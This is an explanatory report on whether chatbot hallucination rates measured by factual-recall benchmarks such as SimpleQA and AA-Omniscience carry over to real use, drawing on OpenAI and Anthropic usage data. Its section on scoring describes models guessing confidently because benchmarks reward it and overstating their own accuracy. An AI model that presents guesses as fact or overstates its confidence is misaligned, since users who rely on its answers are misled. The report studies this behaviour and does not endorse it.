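# Whether benchmark error rates apply to the tasks people actually give chatbots

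## The argument that everyday use tolerates errors

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text until it predicts the next word well. In post-training, they adjust it to produce replies that are judged good, for instance by giving it examples of ideal answers or rewarding replies that a grader scores highly.

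A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a chatbot presents as fact. It usually reads as well as a true one. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. (Some researchers use the word differently, for any output that has no grounding in the training text or in the user's message.)

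Both pre-training and post-training contribute to the problem. Spelling and grammar follow regular patterns, so a model that has learned them rarely gets them wrong, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is a special case of a more general result about using the model's own probabilities to sort valid statements from invalid ones. If there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and the model's probabilities fit its training text, the model will generate errors at a rate of at least roughly twice the share that this sorting gets wrong. Post-training could in principle remove such errors by teaching the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage that because they award a point for a right answer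 and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such tests, a model scores better on average by guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, than by admitting ignorance.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to score models. The error rates that alarm people come mostly from factual-recall benchmarks, which consist of short questions, usually asked without web search so that the score reflects what the model retained from training. The error rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly. A reply that gives no specific answer counts as an abstention, not an error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that on a recall benchmark called SimpleQA, the company's o4-mini model had an error rate of 75%, while a newer model that abstained on about half the questions had an error rate of 26%. Models have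 improved since, but test-makers have also made the questions harder. On Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which leaves out questions that had become too easy, the best model in late 2026 answered 68% of questions correctly.

None of this slowed the spread of ChatGPT. It had a million registered users within five days, more than 100 million weekly users after a year, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. That is close to a tenth of the world's adults, though Chatterji and colleagues note that there are somewhat more accounts than people using them. By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

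### The six steps

Put the test scores beside the user numbers and it looks as though a billion people rely on a tool that often misinforms them. A common defence of chatbots denies this, on the ground that people mostly use them for things where a mistake does little harm. Spelled out in full, it goes like this:

1. The alarming error rates come from factual-recall benchmarks.
2. Most real use is something else, such as drafting, editing and brainstorming.
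3. Mistakes in that other use are visible or harmless.
4. Users sort their tasks accordingly, and take important questions of fact elsewhere.
5. Benchmark error rates therefore overstate the risk that users face.
6. Taking up chatbots was therefore rational.

The first four steps are empirical, so evidence could show any of them to be false. Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination gives the defence some initial support, since it predicts much more trouble with rare, arbitrary facts, the kind that recall tests cover, than with fluent prose. The claim about real use is less secure. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that writing, practical guidance and information-seeking together make up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, and a lot of practical guidance depends on facts. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that "asking" was still the largest category of use outside work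 in 2026.

Even if most tasks are harmless, step 5 does not follow. An error rate measures only the share of answers that are wrong, while risk also depends on whether the user catches a wrong answer and how much harm it does if they don't. If someone sends nineteen requests to reword an email and one question about whether two medicines mix safely, nearly all of their risk comes from the medicine question. If recall tests represent that question well, their poor fit to the other nineteen requests is little reassurance.

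Step 6 is a judgment that depends on what people could have known about the errors and what they would have used instead. Two people who agreed on every number could still reach different conclusions.

### Who has made the argument

The earliest careful version of this argument appeared on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They used "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech that aims to persuade without regard for truth. Language models fit the description, they wrote, because developers train them to produce plausible text. But they named three kinds of task for which such a system could be extremely useful: those where the user can easily check the answer, such as debugging a program; where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction; and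 where the training text itself supplies a source of truth, such as translation.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave users much the same advice that month, in tweets collected in VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO admits ChatGPT risks*: "fun creative inspiration; great! reliance for factual queries; not such a good idea". The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2023) made the point in *Unbundling AI* with a biography of himself that ChatGPT had got wrong. It was useless for finding out where he went to university, he wrote, but might be perfect for someone inventing a character in a novel. In January 2025, in *Are better models better?*, Evans used the same point to explain why software development and marketing had adopted the technology first. He argued that mistakes in those fields are generally easy to see or test for, and that much marketing copy has no wrong answer.

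Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, gave a longer list in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in December 2024. His post *15 times to use AI and 5 not to* includes brainstorming, work that the user has the expertise to judge quickly, and summaries where an error would do little harm. Mollick added that many real-world tasks are "tolerant of error", since humans make mistakes too. In a later comment, which the programmer Simon Willison reposted in May 2025, Narayanan gave the rule of thumb that an error-prone tool still helps if checking its output takes less time than doing the work.

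These writers supply all or part of steps 1 to 3, but they don't establish step 4 as a fact. Altman, Narayanan and Mollick told people to sort their tasks, but the defence needs people to have done so. Mollick wrote that no general manual exists for what the systems do badly and that users have to find out by trial and error, so some of the sorting happens after the mistake. Narayanan warned that people who turn to AI when they feel like it are unlikely to think through the risks.

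The argument is now used to defend everyday use, but Narayanan and Kapoor first used their three kinds of task to show how few uses were safe. For many applications, they wrote, "even a 10% failure rate is too high", and they expected legitimate uses to remain fairly limited unless accuracy improved. They thought it far from obvious that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life, whether for learning or in place of a search engine, but people did. Either more uses were safe than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed, or the models became accurate enough to make more uses safe, or a great many people are using chatbots for tasks where the error rate is too high. The current defence depends on ruling out the last explanation.

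### Three ways a task can tolerate error

A task is error-tolerant if a mistake is impossible, visible at a glance, or easy to correct. A task can be error-tolerant because of the kind of output it calls for, what the user already knows, or the text the user supplies.

The simplest case is a task that doesn't depend on facts. If a parent asks for a bedtime story about a dragon who is afraid of heights, the story may be dull, but it can't be factually wrong. The same is true of brainstorming until someone acts on an idea. A suggested name for a bakery isn't true or false, for example, but using it could cause problems if another bakery already owns it.

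Other tasks involve facts, but the user can see when one is wrong. Someone asks for an email to move Thursday's dental appointment, the draft says Tuesday, and the sender changes it. This is safe because the sender knows the right day, so the same task can tolerate errors for one person and not for another. Evans drew the boundary at questions that have a definitely right answer and that a non-expert could check only by repeating all the work, and could not use a language model for those at all.

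Even within programming, some tasks tolerate errors better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor included debugging on their list because a programmer can generally confirm a bug once a chatbot has pointed it out. They were more worried about code that the chatbot writes from scratch, and cited a study in which Copilot, an AI coding assistant, generated insecure code 40% of the time. A program with a security hole can still run normally, so the user may not notice the problem.

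Finally, everyday use can tolerate errors when the model works from text that already contains the truth. Suppose a tenant pastes in a letter from a landlord and asks for a version in plain English. The model needs no facts about the tenancy from its training, and the tenant can check a doubtful sentence against the letter. Such requests are common. About two-thirds of the writing requests that Chatterji and colleagues classified asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text the user had provided. Narayanan and Kapoor had a slightly different kind of text in mind, the many web pages that exist in several languages, from which a model can learn how one language corresponds to another.

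Supplied text makes mistakes less likely and easier to trace, but it does not rule them out. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three rather than one, even though the word was in the question. Evans asked ChatGPT how many elevator operators there were in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT gave a wrong number, and it kept giving wrong numbers after Evans uploaded the census document and explained where in it to look. Both trials used models from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well answer correctly. But as long as models make any mistakes, a supplied document helps catch them only if the reader opens it and finds the relevant passage.

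### The case against

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that obvious hallucinations are a less serious problem than "careless speech", their term for small inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone, which can convince experts as well as laypeople. If they are right, a defence that divides mistakes into visible ones and harmless ones leaves out the most important group, and users who occasionally catch an obvious mistake learn little about the ones they missed.

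They also doubt that users can sort their tasks. People tend to attribute understanding to anything that produces fluent language and to overestimate technology's abilities. Chatbot replies rarely indicate a level of confidence. The companies print warnings, but Wachter and colleagues consider them easy to miss and think users pay more attention to a chatbot's correct answers.

They also object that the defence considers the risk to each user individually, whereas careless speech does cumulative damage to science, education and a society's shared knowledge. Soon after ChatGPT's release, for example, people posted thousands of incorrect chatbot answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for points. Because the answers were in the right style, experts had to vet them one by one, and the site banned chatbot answers within a week. According to Narayanan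 and Kapoor, the people who posted the answers stood to gain points, while the harm fell on the moderators and anyone who tried the code.

Some of the writers whose premises the defence relies on concede much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that mistakes were becoming harder to spot, even for experts, because the models were getting better at sounding convincing as fast as they were getting more accurate. Alongside its list of good uses, One Useful Thing similarly warns that hallucinations are very plausible and that research suggests people "don't even try" to find them.

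A defender can answer that careless speech is mainly a problem for explanations and factual answers, and that a reworded email does nothing to degrade science. That reply is fair, but its strength depends on how much of real use is rewording and how much is explanation. On the critics' side, Wachter and colleagues rely partly on psychological experiments in which people found fast, confident speech more persuasive, and they acknowledge that the link to belief in chatbot output needs further research. They also say that the long-term harms are hard to measure. They give a good reason to doubt that mistakes are always visible or harmless, but they don't estimate how often mistakes are both hidden and harmful.

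## What factual-recall benchmarks measure

People who defend everyday chatbot use argue that the alarming error rates come from factual-recall benchmarks and so overstate the risk. The questions in these benchmarks are not a sample of what people ask chatbots, and one of the most quoted percentages is not a share of all the questions.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

The 75% error rate for o4-mini comes from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. Human annotators wrote the questions, and each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second annotator then answered without seeing the first one's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed.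 About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and the next most common source is Fandom, a site of fan-written encyclopedias.

As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions. Wei and colleagues estimate from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, for example because two reputable sources give different dates. Faulty questions would therefore explain only a small part of a 75% error rate.

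The selection rule matters much more. While writing a question, annotators looked at four replies from OpenAI models, nearly all of them versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. Suppose all four replies were right on 900 of 1,000 drafted questions. The annotators could keep only the other 100, and on those the replies would be wrong at least 25% of the time on average because of the rule alone. Across all 1,000, the average error rate would be between 2.5% and 10%. Wei and colleagues don't say how many drafts the annotators discarded, so a SimpleQA score can't be converted into an error rate for all the questions they drafted.

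The questions were hard for other companies' models too. GPT-4o got 38% right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, got 29%.

Another language model compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its decisions and disagreed with two. A reply containing a mistake is marked incorrect even if the mistake is hedged. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. The reply "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" counts as incorrect. A reply that asks for more context, or suggests looking the answer up online, counts as not attempted, and the exchange ends there. In a real conversation, the user could supply the context, switch on web search or ask whether the model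 is sure.

### Three percentages from the same answers

When models can abstain, accuracy alone does not determine the error rate. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its models, whose SimpleQA results are in the first three rows below. The other two rows show the same wrong answers as shares of different totals.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 22% | 24% |
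| Abstained, out of all questions | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, out of attempted answers | 26 ÷ 48 = 54% | 75 ÷ 99 = 76% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 26 ÷ 78 = 33% | 75 ÷ 76 = 99% |

The error rate, in the third row, is the chance that someone who asks a question like these will get a false answer. A person who already has a specific answer and wonders whether to believe it needs the share of attempted answers that were wrong. For gpt-5-thinking-mini that is 54%, so even the more cautious model was wrong more often than right when it gave an answer. Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly show what a model does when it doesn't know. In those cases o4-mini almost always gave a wrong answer, while gpt-5-thinking-mini did so a third of the time.

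The choice also changes how far apart the models look. The error rate for o4-mini was nearly three times the newer model's when measured over all questions, but only 1.4 times when measured over attempted answers.

### A 70% hallucination rate that means 22%

By September 2025, according to OpenAI, some models were scoring close to 100% on SimpleQA. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a harder successor. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, health, law and software engineering. An automated system built on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative publications, and the firm tried them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. The aim was that only an expert in the field would know the answer. One question asks for the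 higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. (It is 24.8.)

The model gets no documents and no tools, and has to reply with the answer alone. Its instructions also say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts the replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted, and Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

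- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions answered correctly.
- **Net score**, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly.

The last of these needs converting before anyone can use it as an error rate:

error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

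Version 1.1 of the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, 68%, and a net score (correct minus wrong) of 46. The model therefore answered about 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions wrongly. The hallucination rate divides that 22% by the 32% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which gives roughly 70%. Reading this rate as the share of the model's answers that are false would overstate that share by a factor of about three.

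Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is *a*, then *a* − 0.11(1 − *a*) = 0.54, which makes *a* about 59%. So it answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1, but it gave wrong answers to only about 5% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers more than four times as often on the same difficult test in the same season.

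Confusion about the denominator can make a falling error rate look like a rising one. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reported that it was both the most accurate model yet measured, at 57%, and the most prone to hallucinate, at 86%. The article correctly explained that the 86% applied to cases where the model didn't know the answer, but concluded that the best models were not improving, only growing more confident when wrong. As a share of all questions, GPT-5.5's error rate was 0.86 × 43% = 37%. GPT-5, which Jackson and colleagues had tested the year before, had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, which gives an error rate of 49%. The hallucination rate had therefore risen by five points while the share of all questions answered wrongly had fallen by twelve.

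The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports similarly mixed results. Claude Opus 5's benchmark score improved by 7 points, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

A low hallucination rate can also mislead. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed 1% as the lowest rate on the older version of the test, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, however little it knows. Jackson and colleagues point out that the net score has a related flaw, since a model that refused every question would have scored 0, enough for fourth place out of 36 when the test came out. None of the models they tested came close to refusing every question.

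### Why the usual scoring rewards guessing

o4-mini attempted 51 more questions in every hundred than gpt-5-thinking-mini did. It ended up with two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, it wins.

Kalai and colleagues generalize their birthday example by proving that when only right answers earn points, abstaining is never a model's best move, however unsure it is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but under its marking scheme that answer could still score lower than a passable reply containing hallucinations.

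Even SimpleQA, which is meant to test whether models can recognize the limits of their knowledge, has this problem in a weaker form. Its summary score is an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that are correct. For *c* right answers, *i* wrong ones and *n* abstentions, the formula is 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*). A model gains on average by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above about half its current F-score, a lower threshold than the 50% that Wei and colleagues warn about. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38%, so any guess with a one-in-four chance of being right would have raised its score on average.

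Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to deduct points for mistakes. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose chance of being right is *p*, answering then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, one mistake cancels the points from nine correct answers. AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point per mistake, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. That seems reasonable for a quiz, but few people would want a chatbot to name a drug dose with only a 50% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm, but that this depends too much on the application and the user to be practical.

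The argument proves that guessing gets the best score, but not that the tests made the models guess. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives for developers. Many models do keep guessing when the instructions change, though, and answer wrongly on AA-Omniscience even after being told that it is better to admit ignorance.

Hallucination rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a rate of 51% for the OpenAI model on the older version of the test, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by four points at the same time, so the drop did not come from declining questions the model would have answered correctly. Artificial Analysis now gives hallucination rate its own 5% weight in its overall index, alongside 10% for accuracy on the same questions.

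### Easy questions, asked more than once

A Google benchmark suggests that models' failures aren't limited to the obscure facts in recall tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 tasks that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that solves one version also solves the others, and whether it does so every time.

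On a single try, the best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the tasks right. When a model had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%. They scored 100% when only their best attempts within a family counted, so they sometimes failed tasks they were able to do.

The 86% is a share of families, so it doesn't mean that 14% of answers were wrong. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because if failures are random, a model that succeeds on 97% of single tries will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

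The exam also doesn't show that 2% to 4% of ordinary easy requests fail. Like SimpleQA's, its questions were chosen because models got them wrong. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and reviewers thought a failure would look absurd. Visual perception, which matters little for tasks like rewording an email, accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Some of the exam is closer to everyday writing. For example, 52 prompts test whether a model can follow strict instructions about format or what to leave out.

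It matters to the defence mainly because it bears on the claim that users sort their tasks. People can learn by trial and error which tasks are safe only if success on one request is good evidence of success on a similar one later. That mostly holds for the best models, but not for the weakest of the 12 that Kelly and colleagues charted, which was consistent on only 19% of families.

### What carries over to ordinary use

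A model's error rate on these benchmarks isn't an estimate of its error rate in ordinary use. Test-makers deliberately removed the questions that models answered easily, so scores of 22% or 75% wrong apply only to the harder questions that were left. An error rate for ordinary use has to come from real user messages, and OpenAI has measured GPT-5 on those separately.

Ordinary use is not necessarily safer than the benchmarks in every respect. Web search supplies facts that a model lacks, but Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's existing knowledge affects how well it searches, since it has to understand the terms and acronyms in a question to look for the right thing. People asking a chatbot questions at home are also unlikely to tell it, as AA-Omniscience does, that no answer is better than a wrong one.

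Recall tests also call for a name, a date or a number, whereas a chatbot's usual reply may contain dozens of factual claims. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones. A longer reply gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but it can also include a hedge or an explanation that makes the user doubt a wrong claim. SimpleQA gives no credit for hedging a wrong answer, and AA-Omniscience instructs models to leave out explanations.

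Overconfidence is more likely to carry over to ordinary use, because it comes from the model rather than the selection of questions. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the more confident answers were more often right, but all the models consistently overstated their accuracy. Repetition was a better indicator of whether an answer was correct. When the researchers asked the same question 100 times, the answers a model gave more often were more likely to be right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. Even if a user asks only twice, a changed answer is a reason to check.

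The link between rarity and error should also hold for the questions people ask chatbots. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts it, and *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found it in practice. A chatbot should therefore be more likely to get an uncommon drug interaction or a local tenancy rule wrong than the date the Second World War ended. As *PhantomBench* points out, rare and specialised terms are common in medicine and law, where people turn to a model because they lack the expertise themselves. That lack of expertise also makes it hard for them to notice a wrong answer.

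## What people ask chatbots to do

Benchmark questions are a poor sample of what people ask chatbots. Those who argue that benchmark error rates don't apply to real use also claim that people mostly ask for drafting, editing, brainstorming and other work that tolerates mistakes. AI companies can check this claim because the messages pass through their servers. OpenAI's figures, which are the most detailed, show that drafting, editing and brainstorming make up about a third of ChatGPT use, while questions and requests for advice make up nearly half. The share of factual questions also rose by more percentage points than that of any other topic.

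### How to classify messages that nobody reads

Chatterji and colleagues, most of them OpenAI employees, randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. An automated filter removed personal details, and nobody on the team read the messages. A language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted each message into one of 24 kinds of request, which the researchers grouped into seven broad topics. Some messages make no sense alone, so the researchers also gave the model up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation. For example, it helps to know that someone who wrote "10 more" had just asked for cultural activities to do with teenagers.

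The model has to guess what each user wanted, so the researchers compared its guesses with human ones. Since they had ruled out reading ChatGPT messages, they took 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of another chatbot had agreed to share. Three people labelled each message. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

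Kappa is about 0 for random labelling and 1 for perfect agreement. On the broad topics, the model's kappa against the most common human label was 0.56, while the human labellers averaged 0.47 with each other. If two labellers would agree on 20% of messages by chance, a kappa of 0.56 means they agree on about 65%. The topic labels are therefore rough, but no rougher than human labels. The model did better at distinguishing questions from requests for output (0.74) and work from private use (0.83).

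Most of the confusion was between two neighbouring topics. Seeking Information covers facts that should be the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Practical Guidance covers advice that depends on the person, such as a training plan for someone who hopes to meet those times. The model used the first label less often than the human labellers did, and the second more often. This is less of a problem for testing the defence, because a wrong fact can spoil either kind of answer. The combined share of the two topics is more reliable than either share alone.

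With a million messages, sampling error is tiny, and the bigger concern is which users the sample excludes. The researchers left out business, enterprise and education accounts, people who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages, and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in. They also left out deleted conversations and closed or banned accounts.

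Some of these gaps probably make the defence look weaker than it is. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that figures from consumer accounts understate use at work and in education, and people at work ask for more writing. Other gaps may make the defence look stronger than it is. Teenagers presumably ask for a lot of explanations of schoolwork. People may also be more likely to delete a conversation about an illness or a debt than one about a cover letter, though we can't tell from the study.

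Despite these gaps, message logs are better evidence than what people say in public about their use. In April 2025, the Harvard Business Review published a ranking of uses that Marc Zao-Sanders had compiled from online articles and posts on forums such as Reddit. Therapy and companionship came first, but in OpenAI's logs, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. People are probably less likely to post on a forum about routine uses, such as shortening a paragraph.

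### From writing to asking

The mix of requests changed a lot during the study. These are the five largest topics, as shares of all consumer messages:

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical Help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |

Writing includes drafting, editing and translation. In July 2024 it was easily the most common topic, so it was reasonable to defend chatbots on the ground that people mostly used them to write. A year later, people asked for information as often as they asked for help with writing.

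The number of writing messages sent to ChatGPT rose even as their share fell, because total use grew from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025. Multiplying the shares by these totals shows that writing messages nearly quadrupled, from about 160 million to 630 million a day. Requests for information grew about tenfold, from about 60 million to 630 million a day.

The fall in Technical Help also weakens the defence, since programming is one of its best examples of a task whose result the user can test. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding tools that use the same models outside ChatGPT. If so, they still benefit from AI in a setting that tolerates errors, but their use no longer supports the claim about what people do with a chatbot.

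The defence fits office work much better than private life. Writing accounted for about 40% of work messages in mid-2025, and for 52% over the whole study among people in management and business jobs. But work messages had fallen from 47% of all messages to 27%. If Writing was 24% of all messages and 40% of work messages, it was only about 18% of non-work messages, where most of the growth was.

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means wanting the chatbot to produce something, and "expressing" covers greetings, feelings and other messages in which the user wants neither. Over the whole period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Asking and doing were level in July 2024, but by late June 2025 asking was at 52% and doing at 35%. The labelling model applied "doing" slightly more often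 than people did, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain asking's lead.

These labels don't closely match how much error a task can tolerate. A request for an industry report counts as "doing", and the report can contain many false statements. Still, drafting and editing fall almost entirely under "doing", as do requests for pictures and code. If all of these made up 35% of messages, drafting and editing can't have been most of what people wanted.

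OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series called Signals. According to OpenAI, the series samples 100,000 messages a month and gives the labelling model the same instructions as before. It also adds a little random noise to every count so that nobody can trace a published figure back to a particular message. The noise and the smaller sample affect the figures for a single American state, but hardly change worldwide totals.

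In August 2026, OpenAI reported that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the three leading uses. Multimedia was growing fastest and had reached 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image generator in April. The company's headline was that people were moving "from asking to doing", but the evidence came from the workplace, where people were more than twice as likely to want something produced as elsewhere.

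### Counting the tasks that tolerate errors

The 24 narrower labels allow a direct test of the word "most". Averaged over the whole study, the figures that Chatterji and colleagues give work out roughly as follows:

| Kind of request | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Writing (28%) and creative ideas (4%) | 32% |
| Seeking Information (21%), tutoring (10%), how-to advice (8.5%), and health, fitness and beauty advice (6%) | 46% |
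| Programming, calculation and data analysis | 8% |
| Images and other media, small talk, role play, personal reflection, and unclear requests | 15% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Drafting, editing and brainstorming make up about a third of use, and information and advice make up nearly half. By the end of the study, Writing and Seeking Information each accounted for 24% of use. Assuming the make-up of Practical Guidance hadn't changed, drafting, editing and brainstorming had fallen to about 28%, and information and advice had risen to about 49%.

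A third may even be too generous, because less of the writing starts from the user's own text than Chatterji and colleagues suggest. They reach their figure of two-thirds by adding editing (10.6% of all messages), translation (4.5%) and "argument or summary generation" (3.6%). But their instructions to the labelling model define this last category as arguments and summaries on topics that the user has *not* provided in detail. The examples include a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln and a summary of the theory of relativity, for which the model has to supply the facts itself.

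Without that category, the share of writing that starts from the user's own text drops from two-thirds to 54%, or 15% of all messages. Users can't check some translations either. One of the study's examples is "How do you say Happy Birthday in Hindi?", and someone who needs to ask that won't notice a wrong answer.

A defender can fairly reply that drafting, editing and brainstorming were only examples, and that many other requests also tolerate errors. Someone who asks how to turn off a screensaver will find out within a minute whether the advice works. A student who gets a muddled explanation of derivatives can turn to a textbook or a teacher. If all how-to advice and tutoring count as error-tolerant, the total rises from 32% to 51%, a slim majority.

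Pictures and small talk could reasonably be included too, since neither a drawing of an astronaut on a unicorn nor a greeting can be false. Adding the whole last row of the table brings the total to about 65%, or 55% without tutoring.

Each of these additions includes some requests that don't belong. The how-to category includes what to try when a car won't start and how to replace a flat tyre, where a missed step could injure someone. The media category includes a blind user's request for a description of a photo, which the user has no way to check. Tutoring is the most doubtful addition because learners don't yet know the material. A mistake there usually does little harm, but it's hard to argue that the learner would notice it.

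The errors run in the other direction too. Under Seeking Information, the study's examples include the name of a song from a line of its lyrics, and a person who knows the song will recognise the title. Recipes are in the same topic, and a cook may well notice if the salt is off by a factor of ten. (So is the question of whether turkey bacon is halal, where the cook has to take the answer on trust.)

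About half of all use therefore seems a fair estimate of the share that can tolerate errors, with a wide margin on either side. The estimate can't be much more precise because OpenAI designed the labels to show which abilities people want from ChatGPT, not what would happen if the answer were wrong, and the same label can cover a harmless request and a dangerous one.

The table may be more useful for counting the messages that remain after every reasonable concession to the defence. Even if writing, creative ideas, tutoring, how-to advice, pictures and conversation were all perfectly safe, and people always checked the results when programming or doing sums, Seeking Information and health advice would still make up 27% of messages. In June 2025 that was about 700 million messages a day. The error rate on these would still matter, however safe the other 73% were.

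### The same third among Claude users

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, initially had a very different user base from ChatGPT's. Chatterji and colleagues note that programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations in Anthropic's early 2025 figures, compared with 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages. By February 2026, personal use and simple factual questions had become more common on Claude.

In mid-2026 Anthropic began to label conversations by what they produced, using more than 30 categories. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). About a third of outputs were conversational, such as explanations and guidance. About another third were written products, such as documents and presentations, and about a sixth were code and other technical work.

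The change since 2025 is partly due to what Anthropic counts. These figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not Claude Code, where much of the programming now happens. Earlier editions of the index also used samples from a single week. For both reasons, the two sets of figures should not be read as a single trend.

Written work accounts for about a third of Anthropic's conversations, a share similar to ChatGPT's, even though the two companies' users, categories and units of counting all differ. Writing would probably make up a larger share if Anthropic counted messages instead, because the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back and forth. But the conversation may be the better unit for judging risk, since 13 rounds spent on one article are closer to one task than to 13.

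Anthropic's breakdown by purpose shows the same contrast between work and personal use as OpenAI's. Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), followed by explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). Personal conversations most often produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%), and only 6% produced a document.

Coursework fell in between. Documents made up 21% and explanations 20%, while educational materials and academic papers had smaller shares. When a student asks for a finished paper on a subject they don't already know, the chatbot supplies every fact in it as well as the writing.

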